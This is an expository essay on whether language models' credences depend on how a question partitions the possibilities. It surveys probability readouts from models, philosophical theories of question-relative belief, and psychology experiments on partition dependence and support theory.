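# Whether Language Models Hold Credences Only Relative to a Question

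## Credences, partitions and how a probability is read off a language model

Researchers have several ways of getting a probability out of a language model, and they often treat it as a measure of the model's credence, or how strongly it believes something. Some philosophers hold that belief is always relative to a question, so what a person believes about a spy's whereabouts can depend on whether the question is which city the spy is in or which country. If the same is true of language models, researchers must choose a question before they can find out how probable a model takes something to be.

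Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied models that look at an image and return one probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They asked one small model, d3-lite, where a guitar was relative to a dog. With three separate options, it gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. The researchers then kept the same image but merged two of the options into "upper left or bottom right". The model gave the merged option 0.31 and picked "center" instead. The merged option is true whenever "upper left" is true, so it cannot be less probable. This case is extreme, but across the researchers' tests, merged options got on average 11.5 percentage points less than the summed probabilities of the separate options they combined.

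d3-lite may have had one credence, near 0.98, that the guitar was at the upper left or the bottom right, and the second question failed to bring it out. It may instead have had two credences in that event, one for each way of dividing up the options. Or it may have had no credence at all, only a tendency to spread numbers over lists.

### Credence, question and partition

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, in a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being 99% confident that Paris is in France, which is a credence, from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is, which is a belief about chances. Full belief has no degrees. Someone who thinks that it will rain believes it outright, whether firmly or tentatively.

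In an invented example, someone asks a model where an author was born, and the model gives Berlin 0.40, Paris 0.35 and Lyon 0.25, with no other birthplace possible. The three cities form a partition, a division of the possibilities into cells of which exactly one is true. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, follows a tradition in the study of language that identifies the meaning of a question with such a partition, whose cells are the complete answers. "Which city was she born in?" has the cells Berlin, Paris and Lyon, while "Was she born in Berlin?" has only two, yes and no.

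Merging the cells Paris and Lyon into one gives the partition for "Which country was she born in?", whose cells are Germany and France. The country partition is a coarsening of the city partition, and the city partition is a refinement of the country partition.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. No probability may be negative, the probabilities of the cells must add up to 1, and when A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of their probabilities (additivity). Given the probabilities for the three cities, France as a whole must therefore get 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 for the set to be coherent.

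Someone who bets at incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bookmaker trades tickets at d3-lite's probabilities, and each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. A customer sells the bookmaker a ticket on "upper left" for 0.98 and buys one on "upper left or bottom right" for 0.31, which leaves her 0.67 ahead. If the guitar is at the upper left, the ticket she bought pays the 1 that she owes. If it is anywhere else, she owes nothing, so the bookmaker loses money wherever the guitar is. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe a version of this problem that worries software developers, in which a program that acts on such probabilities behaves differently depending on whether someone asked about the options together or one at a time.

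### From tokens to propositions

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. A formula known as softmax turns the scores $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The user chooses the temperature $T$. A low value concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. To write text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

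A language model's token probabilities estimate how likely each token is to come next in a text, not how likely a claim is to be true. The probability it gives "Paris" after "She was born in" depends on style and phrasing as well as on geography. Tokens also don't match propositions one to one. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, and some probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives "triangle" and "Basingstoke" as examples. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, however sound their content, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sequence of fifty tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.000014.

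A readout is a procedure for obtaining a probability from a model. Keeling and Street illustrate the usual readouts with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

Token probability is the most direct. The researcher gives the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of "True" as the next token. If it is 75%, so is the supposed credence. For multiple-choice questions the usual move, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) spells out, is to take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the place where the answer belongs and rescale them so that they add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues propose a more general definition. Ask the model whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and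 ignore the rest:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If assent has probability 0.60, dissent 0.20 and evasions 0.20, the credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. This definition covers only what shows in the model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. Keeling and Street reject all formulas of this type, partly because rewording the question changes the result. Variants for answers longer than a word include the likelihood of the whole sequence and a likelihood corrected for length, both of which *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists under token confidence.

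A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is. If asked "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model may give a stated number, such as "75%". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two possibilities for how the model arrives at this number. The number may reflect only the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

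Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and counts the answers. If 95 replies name David Fincher, that suggests a credence of around 95%. If 40 replies name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the credence in Fincher is more like 40%.

The last readout is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. What a probe's output means depends on the labels in its training data. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false estimates whether a sentence is true. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, instead trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers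 would disagree with one another.

These procedures do not agree well enough to be interchangeable. In five fairly small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly correlated with either sampling agreement or probes (0.086 overall), while sampling agreement and probes agreed moderately with each other in most comparisons. Li and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the statements "the label is X" and "the label is not X", whose probabilities should sum to 1. The model's first-token probabilities summed to about 0.74 on average, and its stated probabilities to about 1.05.

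A readout also fixes a partition, often without anyone saying so. Answer options A to D make four cells, and "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" makes two. Free answers have no cells until somebody decides which of them count as the same ("David Fincher", "Fincher", "the director of *Seven*"), and a probe's cells are set by its training labels. When two readouts disagree, they may have used different questions, so the disagreement isn't enough to conclude that the model has no settled view. This can't explain the disagreement in Li and colleagues' pairs, where both readouts used the same yes/no questions.

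### What "only relative to a question" can mean

Someone who declares that a model's beliefs are relative to a question could mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

**Question-relative belief** is the mildest view. Full belief varies with the question, but credences do not. Holguín defends a theory of this kind for the attitude that people report with the word "thinks". He treats it as a relation between a person, a proposition and a partition. As a first approximation, people think whatever follows from their best guess, which is the cell of the partition in which they have the highest credence. His theory is about people, but it applies easily to the birthplace example, where the best guess is Berlin (0.40) on the city question and France (0.60) on the country question. A model that gave both answers would seem to contradict itself, but its credences could still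 be coherent. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, trace the three-place relation to work by Pérez Carballo, Yalcin and Hoek, who wanted to explain how someone can fail to believe what follows from their own beliefs.

The evidence for question-relative belief would be outright answers that change with the question while the probabilities still add up. The guitar case doesn't provide this evidence because its probabilities don't add up.

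**Partition-dependent credence** is a bolder claim, that the credence in one and the same event changes with the partition in which the event appears. The economists Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, built a formal model of people whose probabilities behave like this. It starts from a support function $\nu$, which gives every event a weight without any requirement that the weights be additive. Within a partition $\pi$, the probability of a cell $E$ is its share of the total weight:

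$$P_\pi(E) = \frac{\nu(E)}{\sum_{F \in \pi} \nu(F)}$$

Suppose each of the three cities has a weight equal to its probability in the example, and Germany and France, each listed as a single item, both have a weight of 0.40. Paris and Lyon still add up to 0.60 on the city question, but France gets 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 on the country question.

A figure of 0.50 for France would not establish the claim by itself, since a noisy readout could also produce it. The shortfall has to remain after averaging over repeated runs and over different orders of the options. Li and colleagues show how to check for run-to-run variation. They put every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and worked out how much incoherence this variation could produce by itself. The incoherence they found was about five times as large. The shortfall also has to depend on the partition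 rather than the wording. This is harder to test because merging options changes the text. For example, "Paris or Lyon" is longer than "Paris" and contains an "or". An experimenter would need to reword the cells while keeping the partition, then change the partition with as little rewording as possible, and see which change affects the probability.

The most radical claim is that the model has **credence gaps**, meaning that it has no credence in propositions the current question does not distinguish. The country question does not separate Lyon from Paris, so on this view a model answering it has no credence, 0.25 or otherwise, that the author was born in Lyon. The city question leaves no gap for France, because France is just Paris and Lyon together. Similarly, Ahn and Ergin mention unforeseen contingencies as one interpretation of their model, where the agent may not yet have a view on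 an event that nobody has listed.

Asking the model about Lyon cannot test this claim, because doing so changes the question and closes the gap. The only direct evidence would come from the model's activations while it works on the country question. If a probe could recover seven-to-five odds for Paris over Lyon from those activations, that would cast serious doubt on the claim, although a defender could still answer that stored information is not a credence until the model uses it. A probe that found nothing would prove little, since the probe might be a poor one.

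The **single-credence view** holds that one coherent set of credences lies behind all of a model's answers, which express it with noise or bias. This view is compatible with question-relative belief, but not with partition-dependent credence or credence gaps. In the birthplace example, it predicts 0.60 for France once the noise averages out and any bias is corrected.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number per case, the supposed degree of belief, could predict a model's outputs. For each of 500 cases in three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments), they collected 16 outputs from a model: a stated probability, two coarser ratings and thirteen yes/no decisions. They held back some outputs and used the hidden number to predict them.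 This worked for the most capable models, where the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is good evidence that capable models have something stable behind their answers. It is weaker evidence about whether their credences depend on the partition, because every event had only two possible states, such as werewolf or not, and the prompts varied the wording, the payoffs and the form of the reply but never those two states. A model with partition-dependent credences could therefore pass. Inferring the hidden numbers from answers about cities and using them to predict answers about countries would separate the two views.

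Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can fit any behaviour if the link between number and output is flexible enough, so they allow only simple links in which a higher degree of belief makes the corresponding action more likely. Explanations that appeal to bias need a similar restriction when options are regrouped. A defender of the single-credence view who fits a separate bias for every partition has in effect conceded that credences depend on the partition. The bias has to come from something else that an experimenter can vary separately, such as the position of an option or a general lean towards "yes".

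Finally there is the **no-credence view**, on which models have no degrees of belief and the numbers measure something else. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that help to cause behaviour, and they find it plausible that language models have them, but they judge the evidence inconclusive. A model would support the no-credence view if its readouts disagreed even on one fixed partition and none of them predicted its behaviour. The weak correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found give the view some support. But their largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and in the best models of Smolin and Wilder a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. The two studies also asked for different things, confidence in the model's own answer in one and the probability of an outside event in the other.

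One argument for the no-credence view does not depend on measurement. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if being false would make it defective. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are defective when they predict the text badly, and a false state that helps prediction is not defective. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make false states defective and so turn the model's states into beliefs. On this argument, a model trained only to predict text could give France a probability of exactly 0.60 on every readout and still have no credence about where the author was born.

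## Theories on which full belief is relative to a question

Philosophers developed the idea of question-relative belief in response to a puzzle about logic, not probability. In the standard model, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, a person's belief state is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that the person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of them. This explains how people can believe things they have never considered. In an example from Kipper and colleagues, a driver who swerves to miss a moose believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, because it is larger in every world the driver has not ruled out.

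The model also implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose Chip knows that the security code on his debit card is 107. Since 107 is prime in every possible world, the code is prime in every world where it is 107, so the model implies that Chip believes his code is prime. But many people know their security code and have no idea whether it is prime. Question-relative theories are meant to preserve the driver's belief about the moose without implying that Chip believes his code is prime.

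### Yalcin: a selection of cells for each question

In 2018 Seth Yalcin replaced the single set of worlds with a selection of cells for each question. Let $Q$ be a question and $B_Q$ the cells of $Q$ that the person still regards as possible. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, a course handout, gives the condition for believing a proposition $p$ relative to $Q$:

$$\bigcup B_Q \subseteq p$$

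In words, $p$ has to be true in every world of every selected cell. A proposition is visible relative to $Q$ if it is a union of cells of $Q$, so every complete answer to $Q$ settles whether it is true. Beliefs in visible propositions are in the foreground, where the person can use them. Beliefs in anything else that follows from the selected cells are in the background.

If Chip's question is "Is the code 107?", he selects the cell "yes". "The code is prime" follows but is not visible, because the cell "no" contains some worlds where the code is prime and others where it isn't. Similarly, Robert Stalnaker's absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. He has a settled view on the question with the cells "butler" and "not the butler", but none on the question with the cells "butler", "chauffeur" and "neither".

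On this account, deduction means moving to a partition fine enough to express both the premises and the conclusion. Finer partitions are more demanding to represent. The number of propositions needed to draw a partition is the base-2 logarithm of its number of cells, rounded up, so the city question in the birthplace example takes two and the country question takes one. People miss consequences of their beliefs because they cannot draw every distinction at once.

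Mandelkern finds this framework far more flexible than Yalcin's examples require. The detective has not thought of the chauffeur, and a simpler theory could explain his case with one set of worlds and the rule that people have beliefs only about questions they are aware of. Mandelkern argues for the extra flexibility with the example of King William III, who believes that he will not fight a war with France. "William believes he will not fight a nuclear war with France" sounds false to some people, but on the simpler theory it is neither true nor false. Yalcin's framework can make it false by letting William rule out war relative to one question and leave nuclear war open relative to another.

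The same freedom limits what the account can explain. It does not include credences, and it does not constrain how the cells selected for one question relate to those selected for another. Someone could answer "Berlin" to the city question and "France" to the country question, or equally well "Lyon" and "Germany".

### Hoek: questions that decisions raise

Daniel Hoek derives constraints of this kind from how beliefs guide action. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) starts from cases where people seem both to have and to lack a piece of information. Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone called, with a smudged phone number. Only the last digits, 6300, are legible. She recognises Romeo's number and goes to see him. Nobody answers the door, so she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. Her going to his house suggests that she believes his number ends in 6300,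 but then it is unclear why she can't dial it.

Hoek proposes that a person is disposed to act on a belief only in decisions that raise the question the belief answers. At home, Juliet faced the question of whose number ends in 6300. In the booth, she faced the question of what the last four digits of Romeo's number are. She has an answer only to the first question.

Hoek uses the tables of decision theory to say which questions a decision raises. Someone choosing between white, red and rosé for a dinner party can draw a table with a row for each wine and a column for each possible dish (chicken, beef or herring). The columns form a partition that models the question "What's for dinner?" In general, a decision raises a question if every option has the same value throughout each cell of the partition that models the question. Someone who believes answer $A$ to question $Q$ is disposed, in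 any decision that raises $Q$, to reject an option that does worse than some alternative in every world where $A$ is true.

Suppose that, in the birthplace example, someone can pay 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if the author was born in France. The ticket has one value throughout France and another throughout Germany, so the decision raises the country question. The ticket also has a single value within each city, so the decision raises the city question too. A person who believes "Berlin" on the city question will turn the ticket down, since buying it loses money in every world where the author was born in Berlin. That belief guides every other decision about countries in the same way, and Hoek counts anyone with these dispositions as believing "Germany" on the country question.

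Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, turns this into a standard for rational belief. When one question is a coarsening of another, a rational person believes exactly those answers to the coarser question that their view on the finer one entails. Someone who thinks that the date is 13 March must also think that the month is March. If two questions share a coarsening, a person's views on them must agree about it. These constraints connect a person's beliefs in what Hoek calls a web of questions, but they don't rule out every inconsistency.

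The loose ends in the web explain why deduction is useful even though it adds no information. Joe believes he has to go to Sarah's party and that the party is on Wednesday. His diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, so he also believes he is free then. These beliefs answer separate questions, and Joe can hold all three until he combines them. Once he asks whether he has to be at Sarah's party on Wednesday, he can see the clash and change his plans. According to Hoek, people may fail to ask such a question because they lack the concepts to ask it, because it has too many cells for them to handle, or because it doesn't occur to them.

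By Hoek's standard, a language model that answered "Berlin" to the city question and "France" to the country question would fall short of minimal rationality, whatever its credences were. Yalcin's account allows this pair of answers, and the best-guess theories below recommend it. The hypothesis that a model's beliefs are relative to questions is therefore too vague to test without specifying which of these theories it refers to.

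### The prime-number objection

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) argue that Hoek's theory brings back the problem it was meant to solve. On that theory, Chip could believe that his code is 107 without believing that it is prime, because his question was "Is the code 107?" But he can surely also answer the question "What is the code?", which has a cell for every possible code. Each cell settles whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is a coarsening of that question, and on Hoek's theory Chip must believe that the code is prime. By the same reasoning, he must believe that it is the 28th prime number and a twin prime, and he would have to know every mathematical property of 107 to know his own security code.

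Juliet's case goes wrong in a similar way. In the booth she believes, relative to the question of what Romeo's number is, that it starts with 212-529. She also believes, relative to the yes/no question of whether it ends in 6300, that it does. The second question is a coarsening of the first, so Hoek's theory requires her to combine the two beliefs, which should enable her to dial the whole number.

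Yalcin avoids both of these results because he doesn't require beliefs to carry over from one question to another, but some problems remain. "The code is prime" is visible on the question "What is the code?", since it is a union of cells, and it follows from "The code is 107", so Chip must believe it relative to that question. Partitions of possible worlds also cannot distinguish "The code is a three-digit prime" from "The code is 101 or 103 or 107 or ...", where the list includes every three-digit prime, because the two are true in exactly the same worlds.

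Kipper and colleagues consider three ways out for Hoek and reject them all:

- Chip might believe that the code is prime without believing that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. But he understands the sentence, and if he were choosing a prime code for security, he would care about the number and not about English. Defenders of the standard model could also make this move, which would leave questions with less to explain.
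- Hoek could add impossible worlds, such as one where the code is 107 and not prime. There would then also be worlds where it is 5 July but not July, so "What month is it?" would no longer be a coarsening of "What's the date?" The constraints that hold the web together would no longer apply to anything.
- Hoek could drop the constraints. He has himself derived them from his principle about belief and action, however, so the principle would have to go as well. Kipper and colleagues allow that his derivation of the rule about combining beliefs rests on a questionable assumption, so he might be able to give up that rule alone.

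Hoek's later chapter weakens the result a little by presenting the constraints as a standard for rational believers rather than as conditions on having beliefs at all, though Chip doesn't seem irrational either.

For language models, the more important objection is that many failures of inference have nothing to do with partitions. A chess player can see where every piece stands and still not know whether there is a forced checkmate. Describing the position takes about 133 bits, while answering the checkmate question takes only one, because the question has two cells. If the difficulty came from the fineness of the partition, the checkmate question would be the easier of the two. It is hard because the calculation takes too long. Chip may also recognise his code in a multiple-choice list that includes "none of the above" but be unable to produce it when he has to fill in a blank, or remember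 it on a quiet day but forget it when loud music is playing.

Kipper and colleagues conclude that belief depends on circumstances in general, of which the question is only one, and on the procedure a person uses to reach an answer. They admit that this account is a sketch, but it is useful for checking explanations of what models do. If a model recites 107 and then fails to call it prime, it may have switched to a different question, or it may have failed at the arithmetic. If it picks the right option from a list but cannot produce the same answer without the list, the change of format may matter more than any change in the set of possible answers.

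Teague adds in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes* that a version of the original puzzle also arises for wondering, so restricting what people believe to answers they can see does not fully resolve it.

### Best guesses

On best-guess theories, a person's full beliefs depend on their credences and the question. This makes these theories much easier to apply to a language model, because researchers can measure its probabilities.

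The evidence comes from what people find natural to say. In Mandelkern's version, Susie holds 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery. If Billie holds the other 550, the natural answer to "Who do you think will win?" is "Billie". If 550 different people hold one ticket each, the natural answer is "Susie", although her chance is still 45%. In both cases, the natural answer to "Do you think Susie will win?" is "No". So in the second case, people who know the exact odds seem willing to think that Susie will win relative to one question and that she won't relative to another.

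Holguín explains these answers with the rule that a person may rationally think that $p$, relative to a question, if $p$ follows from their best guess together with what they are sure of. If several cells tie for the highest credence, the best guess is their disjunction. In Holguín's example, James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of three German cities. It seems right to answer "London" if asked which city he is in and "Germany" if asked which country.

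In the birthplace example, a person whose best guess on the city question is Berlin also thinks "Germany" relative to that question, even though their best guess on the country question is France. Relative to any one question, their thoughts are consistent and include whatever follows from them. A conflict appears only when someone combines thoughts that belong to different questions. Holguín uses this to defend ordinary reasoning, arguing that when a person seems to reject a consequence of what they think, the question has usually changed.

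An answer can also stop being the best guess even as it becomes more probable. If new evidence raised the probability of Berlin from 0.40 to 0.45 and that of Paris from 0.35 to 0.50, the person should stop thinking that the author was born in Berlin. No theory that identifies belief with credence above a fixed threshold can reproduce this.

People can be more cautious and leave several cells open instead of naming one. Holguín, Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst all accept a constraint that Holguín calls Cogency, which requires anyone who leaves a cell open to leave open every cell they find more probable. On the city question, this permits "Berlin", "Berlin or Paris" and having no view, but not "Paris or Lyon", which leaves out the most likely city. Yet "Paris or Lyon" is equivalent to "France", the only opinion Cogency permits on the country question.

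*A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) formalizes the choice between bold and cautious answers. The theory's main parameter is a number $t \geq 1$ that measures caution. An answer is dominant if its probability is more than $t$ times that of any rival that covers equally many cells. A rival may not skip a cell whose probability lies between those of two cells it includes. The person believes the dominant answer that covers the fewest cells, and everything that follows from it.

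On the city question, Berlin is 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14, times as probable as Paris, and "Berlin or Paris" is 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, times as probable as "Paris or Lyon". On the country question, France is 1.5 times as probable as Germany. A bold person with $t = 1$ therefore believes "Berlin" and "France". With $t = 1.2$, the person believes "Berlin or Paris" and "France". With $t = 1.4$, the person has no view about the city but still believes "France". The credences are the same in all three cases. A language model run at a temperature near zero behaves much like the bold person, because it almost always produces the most probable option.

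The weak point of these theories is their evidence. Mandelkern raises the possibility that the lottery answers reflect a mistake about probabilities. People might feel surer that Susie will win when the other 550 tickets are spread among many rivals than when one rival holds them all. Their credence would then change with the question, and the case would support partition-dependent credence instead. This is hard to rule out with people, but a researcher can at least check whether a model's probability for "Susie" stays at 0.45 in both versions.

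### Stable beliefs

A best guess may have a very low credence, and it is then a poor basis for action. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, defends a more demanding kind of belief, which requires a credence that is high and would stay high if the person learned more. Leitgeb wants to connect belief with high credence while keeping the principle that rational people believe what follows logically from their beliefs. If belief were just credence above 0.9, someone could believe of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, but not believe that all the tickets will lose.

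*A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines the condition precisely. For a threshold $r$, a set $X$ is stable if

$$P(X \mid Y) > r \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ with } Y \cap X \neq \varnothing \text{ and } P(Y) > 0$$

Here $Y$ stands for anything the person might learn that is compatible with $X$, including nothing. The person believes exactly what follows from the strongest proposition they believe. In Leitgeb's theory this proposition must be stable. If several propositions are stable, the strongest of them gives the boldest beliefs.

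The partition limits what $Y$ can be. On the country question, nobody can learn that the author was not born in Paris, because that proposition is not a union of the cells Germany and France. With $r = 1/2$, the birthplace example gives the following results.

| Question | Answer | Credence | Lowest credence after learning something compatible | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Berlin | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
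| City | Berlin or Paris | 0.75 | 0.58 | yes |
| City | Paris or Lyon | 0.60 | 0.38 | no |
| Country | Germany | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| Country | France | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |

The credence in "Berlin or Paris" falls most on learning that the author was not born in Berlin. That leaves Paris at 0.35 and Lyon at 0.25, so the credence becomes 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, which is still above one half. The credence in "Paris or Lyon" falls below one half, to 0.25/0.65, or 0.38, on learning that the author was not born in Paris. "Paris or Lyon" is the same event as "France", with the same credence of 0.60, so that event is stable when the question is which country the author was born in but unstable when the question is which city.

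The strongest stable belief is thus "Berlin or Paris" on the city question and "France" on the country question. Each is reasonable by itself, but together they entail that the author was born in Paris, which has a credence of only 0.35, below the threshold. A program that asked a model both questions and combined the answers would return Paris, although the model's credence in Berlin is higher.

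Staffel (2016) doubts that stability captures the ordinary notion of belief. She argues that the theory would need further constraints, which would leave stability with nothing to explain. She suspects the same of any theory that derives beliefs from credences without considering what the beliefs are about. Even if she is right, a single coherent set of credences, combined with a sensible rule for turning them into beliefs, can still produce beliefs that conflict from one question to the next.

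Conflicting answers from a model are therefore evidence, at most, that its full beliefs are relative to a question. On the single-credence view, we should also expect such answers from a model that reports its best guess. But the best-guess and stability theories cannot explain probabilities that fail to add up, because both start from coherent credences.

### Fragmentation

Stalnaker, David Lewis, Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo explain conflicting beliefs differently. On their view, a person has several belief states, or fragments, each internally consistent, and uses different fragments for different tasks. Juliet uses one when she reads the note and another when she dials. In Elga and Rayo's version, as Kipper and colleagues describe it, a table assigns a coherent set of credences to each condition in which the person may have to act.

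The two approaches overlap. Hoek counts Yalcin as a fragmentation theorist, because Yalcin's belief states for different questions need not agree. But the conditions in Elga and Rayo's table can also be moods, places or ways of being asked, not just questions.

Fragmentation therefore makes different predictions from best-guess theories in two kinds of experiment. The first keeps the partition and changes the task, for instance by asking for the author's birthplace once in a quiz and once while filling in a form, with the same three cities as options. If credences are fixed, the best guess stays the same, but fragmentation allows it to change. The second keeps the task and changes the partition. If one fragment guides the whole task, its credences are coherent, so its credences in Paris and Lyon must add up to its credence in France. Credences from different tasks need not fit together in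 this way. For example, a model could have a credence in France of 0.60 in the quiz and 0.45 on the form, which no theory with fixed credences allows.

If every question activates its own fragment, the prediction for partitions changes, and credences would vary with the partition. Fragmentation would then be one cause of partition-dependent credence. The guitar case could be an example, unless the new wording caused the difference.

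Hoek objects that fragmentation makes belief too capricious. Someone's belief that beans keep her healthy is a good explanation of why she eats them every day only if the belief is active every day, not just when some separate condition holds. Similarly, anyone who explains a model's answers by fragments must say in advance which prompts activate which fragment, or the explanation will fit any answers.

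Fixed credences do not seem to cover some cases. Elga and Rayo point out that people who can't think of an English word ending in "-mt" will readily agree that "dreamt" ends that way. Jovićević notes that one could describe such people as having a low credence in this fact relative to the first question and a credence of 1 in it relative to the second. He sets such cases aside and holds credences fixed, partly because he doubts that the grouping of alternatives fully explains them. Clarke (2018), in *Assertion, belief, and context*, also makes belief depend on the alternatives a person is considering, but in his theory credences change with those alternatives too.

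## Theories on which probability itself depends on the partition

Theories that start from coherent credences cannot explain a model that assigns France a lower probability than the sum of those it assigns Paris and Lyon. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. They concluded that people's probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described, and economists later formalized this idea in a model of choice.

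### Experiments on people

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed experienced car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its seven branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a diagram that left out three of the branches. The missing faults fell under "all other problems", but the estimate for that branch rose only about half as much as it should have.

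Ahn and Ergin point out that the mechanics must have known about the missing faults and probably failed to think of them. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. The mechanics may have been unsure which branch a fault belonged to (ambiguity), or trusted the diagram to list every important cause (credibility). If they trusted it, the shorter diagram gave them different evidence, and their estimates need not have been mistaken.

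Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) changed only the wording of a question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, describe the original designs and repeat most of them with 603 Americans. Some participants gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. This wording suggests two cells: Sunday will be hotter, or it will not. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cells, one for each day. People who know nothing about the weather and divide their confidence equally among the cells would answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. Psychologists call such an equal division an ignorance prior.

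The original study combined the Sunday question with one about a sports league and one about a share price. Of the people who saw the two-cell wording, 19% answered 1/2 and another 19% answered 1/n, where n is the number of cells in the longer list. Of those who saw the many-cell wording, 8% answered 1/2 and 49% answered 1/n. The table compares the other original results with Ding and Feldman's, with the two-cell wording first in each pair.

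| Event | Equal share | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | no separate figure | 24% / 15% (median) |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 61% / 72% (mean) | 57% / 67% (mean) |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 40% / 23% (median) | 70% / 50% (median) |
| Choosing a bet on a share over a certain $10 | 50% / 3% | 23% / 11% took the bet | 21% / 24% took the bet |

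The weekday question matters most for the interpretation because the many-cell wording raised people's answers. The partition explanation predicts this, since weekdays make up five of the seven cells. If the wording simply made people give lower numbers, it would have lowered these answers too. The job question shows that the effect doesn't require complete ignorance, since participants knew that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants and had read part of a letter of recommendation.

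The replication weakens the case, because most of the differences were smaller than in the original and the choice between a certain $10 and a possible $50 no longer depended on the wording. The partition may therefore change the number people state without changing what they do.

People's probability estimates depend less on the partition when they know more about the subject. Fox and Robert Clemen asked business students at Duke University to estimate how likely recent graduates were to earn salaries in various ranges. According to Ahn and Ergin, the students' answers about Harvard law graduates depended heavily on how finely the researchers had divided the ranges, but their answers about Duke business graduates depended on it much less. When Fox and Clemen asked American students about the closing value of the Jakarta stock exchange, the number of intervals had an extreme effect on the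 answers. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each interval an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a fault diagram were more accurate, but they still didn't allow fully for the branches missing from it.

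### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which Tversky and Koehler call hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some amount of support, $s$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges hypothesis $A$ against a rival $B$, the probability of $A$ is its share of the total:

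$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Replacing a description with a list of its parts usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes". Unpacking $A$ in this way raises the probability of $A$, and unpacking $B$ lowers it.

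A support function explains little if researchers can only infer it from the judgments it is meant to explain, so Tversky and Koehler measured support separately. They asked people to rate the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and to estimate the probability that one team would beat another at home. The probabilities they calculated from the ratings closely matched the estimates, with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

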